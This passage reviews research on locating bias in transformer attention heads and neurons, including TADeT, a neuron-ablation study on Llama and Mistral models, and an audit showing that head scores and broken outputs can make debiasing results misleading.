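After choosing a head, one must still decide which part of it to edit. In *Mitigating Bias in Visual Transformers via Targeted Alignment*, Sudhakar, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) argue that much of the bias is in the queries. They trained an image transformer to recognise smiles in photographs of celebrities, and it performed worse for people without high cheekbones. In its last layer, the average queries for smiling people with and without high cheekbones were 5.82 apart, while the average keys were 3.07 apart.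 These raw distances may overstate how much more bias the queries contain, because queries could simply be longer vectors than keys.

The method, TADeT, trains a small network to guess the protected attribute from the query of the class token, the image model's equivalent of CLS, while the transformer learns to prevent this. A second penalty pulls together the average queries of the image patches. The next table compares TADeT with the same kind of training on the final features. The error-rate gap averages the differences in true and false positive rates between the two groups. The accuracy gap is the difference in balanced accuracy, which weights smiling and non-smiling faces equally.

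| Where the training acts | Error-rate gap | Accuracy gap | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 15.89 | 9.18 | 87.00 |
| Final features | 14.64 | 3.46 | 88.01 |
| Class token's query | 14.34 | 2.98 | 87.90 |
| Class token's query and patch queries | 14.77 | 2.42 | 87.73 |

Moving the training from the final features to the query improved both gaps by less than half a point, so most of the benefit did not depend on the queries. The patch queries are also an odd target because, as in BERT, those in the last layer can't affect the prediction. The second penalty can therefore help only by changing earlier weights. It improved one gap and worsened the other. Sudhakar and colleagues did not try the same training on keys or values.

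In language models, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *I Can Debias*, looked for neurons that help a model avoid bias. A neuron here is one column of the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. They measured how far each layer's output moved when they switched off one of its neurons, for ten questions the model had answered with a stereotype and ten it had answered without one. They wanted neurons whose effect was similar within each group and different between the groups. (As printed, their formula would favour the opposite, so it presumably lacks a minus sign.)

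The selected neurons made up less than 2% of the parameters of two Llama models and a Mistral model. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ambiguous questions from 67–76% to 2–5%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers and matrices lowered it by only 7 to 8 points.

Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that more than 95% of the answers became biased. The questions give no basis for choosing between, say, Daniel and Susan, so the only correct answer is that one can't tell, and naming the person who contradicts the stereotype is also an error. The neurons may therefore help the model to withhold an answer on any subject. Switching them off also lowered scores on other tasks by a third on average.

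The paper reports that the neurons cluster in queries and values. But these models share each key and value among four query heads, so they have far more query neurons than key or value neurons.

| Matrix | Share of all candidate neurons | Share of selected neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 67% | 46–50% |
| Key | 17% | 22–23% |
| Value | 17% | 29–32% |

The proportion of neurons selected is highest among value neurons and lowest among query neurons. This may be partly because each key or value neuron affects four heads, so switching one off changes more of the model. These figures do not support the view that bias resides mainly in queries.

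Zhang and colleagues then trained only the selected neurons on bias questions. Accuracy on ambiguous questions rose to between 97% and 98%, and general ability improved slightly. Training the neurons with the largest weights instead gave almost the same accuracy, so the training data seem to have mattered more than the choice of neurons. On prompts meant to push the model into biased answers, however, training the selected neurons gave accuracies of 89% to 94%, compared with 84% to 88% for the neurons with the largest weights.

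### An audit of what head scores measure

Head scores are useful only if they measure bias. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) tested this by rebuilding DiffHeads on the same two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It closely reproduced the difference between prompting styles. Qwen gave unfair answers to 80% of the questions when it answered directly and 22.5% when it reasoned first. For Llama, the rates were 78% and 17%.

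Unfair answers also tend to be short, since naming a group takes fewer words than explaining a refusal. Alam scored the heads again by comparing long and short answers, regardless of fairness. The new scores correlated with the fairness scores at −0.95 on Qwen and −0.77 on Llama. These results and several further checks suggested that the heads respond to the length of an answer.

An experiment then refuted this explanation. Alam asked Qwen the same 60 questions in four ways, prompting it for a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning, a long explanation or a single short sentence. This produced long unfair answers and short fair ones, which the original data lacked. Alam kept the ten heads selected earlier. With the short-sentence prompt, length explained only 1% of the variation in the heads' score, the opposite of what Alam had predicted.

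The prompt explained 64% of the variation across all four conditions, more than the 52% explained by length and fairness together. Alam's experiment can't show which feature of the prompts was responsible, because their wording and the requested format changed together.

With the prompt held constant, the score did correlate with fairness, at about 0.7 for the 60 short answers. But in 59 of them, the fairness label matched whether the answer named one of the groups. This is partly by definition, because under Alam's rules an answer is unfair only if it names a group. A head that helps write the word "men" would therefore score as high as one that encodes a stereotype about men, and no analysis of these answers could tell them apart.

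Paired sentences avoid the problem of length but have a similar weakness. If two sentences differ only in "he" and "she", comparing them cannot distinguish a head that only detects the pronoun from one that applies a stereotype to it. Alam's argument therefore also applies to the scores used by Yang and colleagues and by Jahan, though Alam did not test them.

The claim that heads' selectivity for unfair answers is concentrated in late layers did not reproduce either. On Qwen, the last four layers held 6.7% of this selectivity, compared with 14.3% expected by chance. On Llama, they held 7.3%, compared with 12.5%. Han and colleagues do not make clear whether the reference direction should come from the head's own layer or the final one, so Alam tried both and found no concentration in late layers with either.

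### Broken output that looks fair

Alam next switched off the selected heads and asked 80 new questions. The unfairness rate is the share of unfair answers among those the rules could classify.

| Model and source of reference direction | Unfairness before | Unfairness after | Unclassifiable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, final layer | 0.762 | 0.775 | 0 of 80 |
| Qwen, same layer | 0.762 | 0.873 | 1 of 80 |
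| Llama, same layer | 0.708 | 0.795 | 7 of 80 |
| Llama, final layer | 0.708 | 0.582 | 25 of 80 |

Unfairness rose in three of the four cases. The exception was an apparent improvement of 0.127 on Llama, but 31% of the answers in that case were unclassifiable, so Alam attributes the improvement to a damaged model. Counting every answer that wasn't unfair as fair would have made the result look even better, with an unfairness rate of 0.40.

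An earlier test on Qwen shows how much the treatment of unclassified answers matters. The unedited model gave 98 unfair answers to 100 questions. With one random set of attention heads switched off, it gave 80 unfair answers, 2 fair ones and 18 that the rules could not classify. Many answers contained errors such as "People from the the north". Unfairness fell from 98% to 80% if the 18 unclassified answers count as fair, but stayed at 98% if they are left out.

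The judge in Han and colleagues' study could only label answers "fair" or "unfair", so it had to give any broken answer one of those labels. Alam did not examine their models' answers, so it is unknown whether broken answers contributed to their gains.

### Random heads and the reversed set

Alam also switched off ten random sets of heads in each model, each with the same number of heads per layer as the selected set. Alam excluded runs with more than 20% unclassifiable answers, which left nine for Qwen and eight for Llama. The unfairness rates in these runs ranged from 0.641 to 1.000 on Qwen and from 0.603 to 0.886 on Llama. Almost any method could therefore look good or bad when compared with a single random set, depending on which set was drawn.

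Two of the random sets of heads tested on Qwen significantly reduced unfairness, with hardly any unclassifiable answers. Alam's statement that no tested set reduced it therefore holds only for sets chosen by score. Some sets of heads can evidently make the answers fairer, but selecting heads by score did not find them.

To check that the test could have detected an effect, Alam reversed the selection and switched off the heads that ranked high for fair answers but not for unfair ones. Eight refusals turned into a choice of one group on Qwen, and thirteen did on Llama. No answer changed the other way on either model. The combined probability of such a result by chance is about 0.00003, so 80 questions were enough to detect a strong effect.

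This control shows that switching off heads can change the answers, but it is weaker evidence that the score identifies the right heads. Qwen originally refused 19 questions. Switching off one random set eliminated all 19 refusals, and two others eliminated 16 and 12, so several random sets had a larger effect than the reversed one. On Llama, the reversed set's effect fell outside the range of the random sets. On Qwen, switching off one of the sets that should have driven unfair answers turned eight refusals into choices and no choices into refusals, which is the effect expected of the reversed set. Alam suggests that the score may pick up heads involved in refusing, which would also fit Zhang and colleagues' results.

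### How far the audit reaches

The audit is much smaller than the original study. Alam used 60 questions to identify heads, while Han and colleagues' dataset has 2,516. The gap may be smaller for identifying heads, because Han and colleagues say they collected the 2,516 questions for evaluation, and in a timing test they identified heads from only 100 answers. Alam's scores were also stable, with a correlation of about 0.95 between halves of the data, but Alam might have found better heads with a larger sample.

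Alam ran both models with weights compressed to 4 bits and did not test how this affects the scores. The original paper doesn't state how many heads to select, and its formula for the selected set contradicts the accompanying figure, so Alam can't rule out that a different reading of the method would lead to other heads.

The labelling rules are another weakness. They matched Alam's judgement on 87% of 120 answers, but no second person checked those judgements. The rules use only the first 250 characters of an answer, and agreement fell to 70% for answers longer than that. Switching off the selected heads made answers longer, though correcting for this increased the measured unfairness.

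The audit therefore doesn't show that Han and colleagues' gains were an artefact. Their method lowered Llama's unfairness by 29 points, while the best of Alam's usable random sets lowered it by about 10. But the two studies used different questions and judges, and the published numbers don't show whether the original improvement came from less stereotyping, more refusals or broken text.

### What a head-level test should report

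To separate these possibilities, a study needs to report separate counts of refusals, stereotyped choices, other choices and broken answers on the same questions it uses to measure bias. Perplexity on encyclopedia text or a score on school mathematics can miss damage that appears only when the model answers questions about social groups.

Researchers should match random control sets to the selected heads in number and layer, and report the full range of the controls' results. Alam recommends at least ten random sets. Ten are enough to reveal a wide spread, but a head set with no special effect would still beat all of them about one time in eleven. Using nineteen would reduce this to one in twenty.

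The test of the edit should also use a measure that wasn't used to choose the heads, as Yang and colleagues' test did. An experimenter has to vary length, wording and the presence of a pronoun separately to show that a score measures bias rather than one of these. Alam's correlations all supported an explanation that turned out to be wrong when an experiment varied such factors separately.

Head edits should also be compared with simpler interventions, such as changing the prompt. In Alam's tests on Qwen, an explicit instruction to be fair lowered the unfairness rate from 0.967 to 0.279 without breaking any answers. Much of the original unfairness came from the role the prompt assigned to the model, and removing that role lowered the rate to 0.180.
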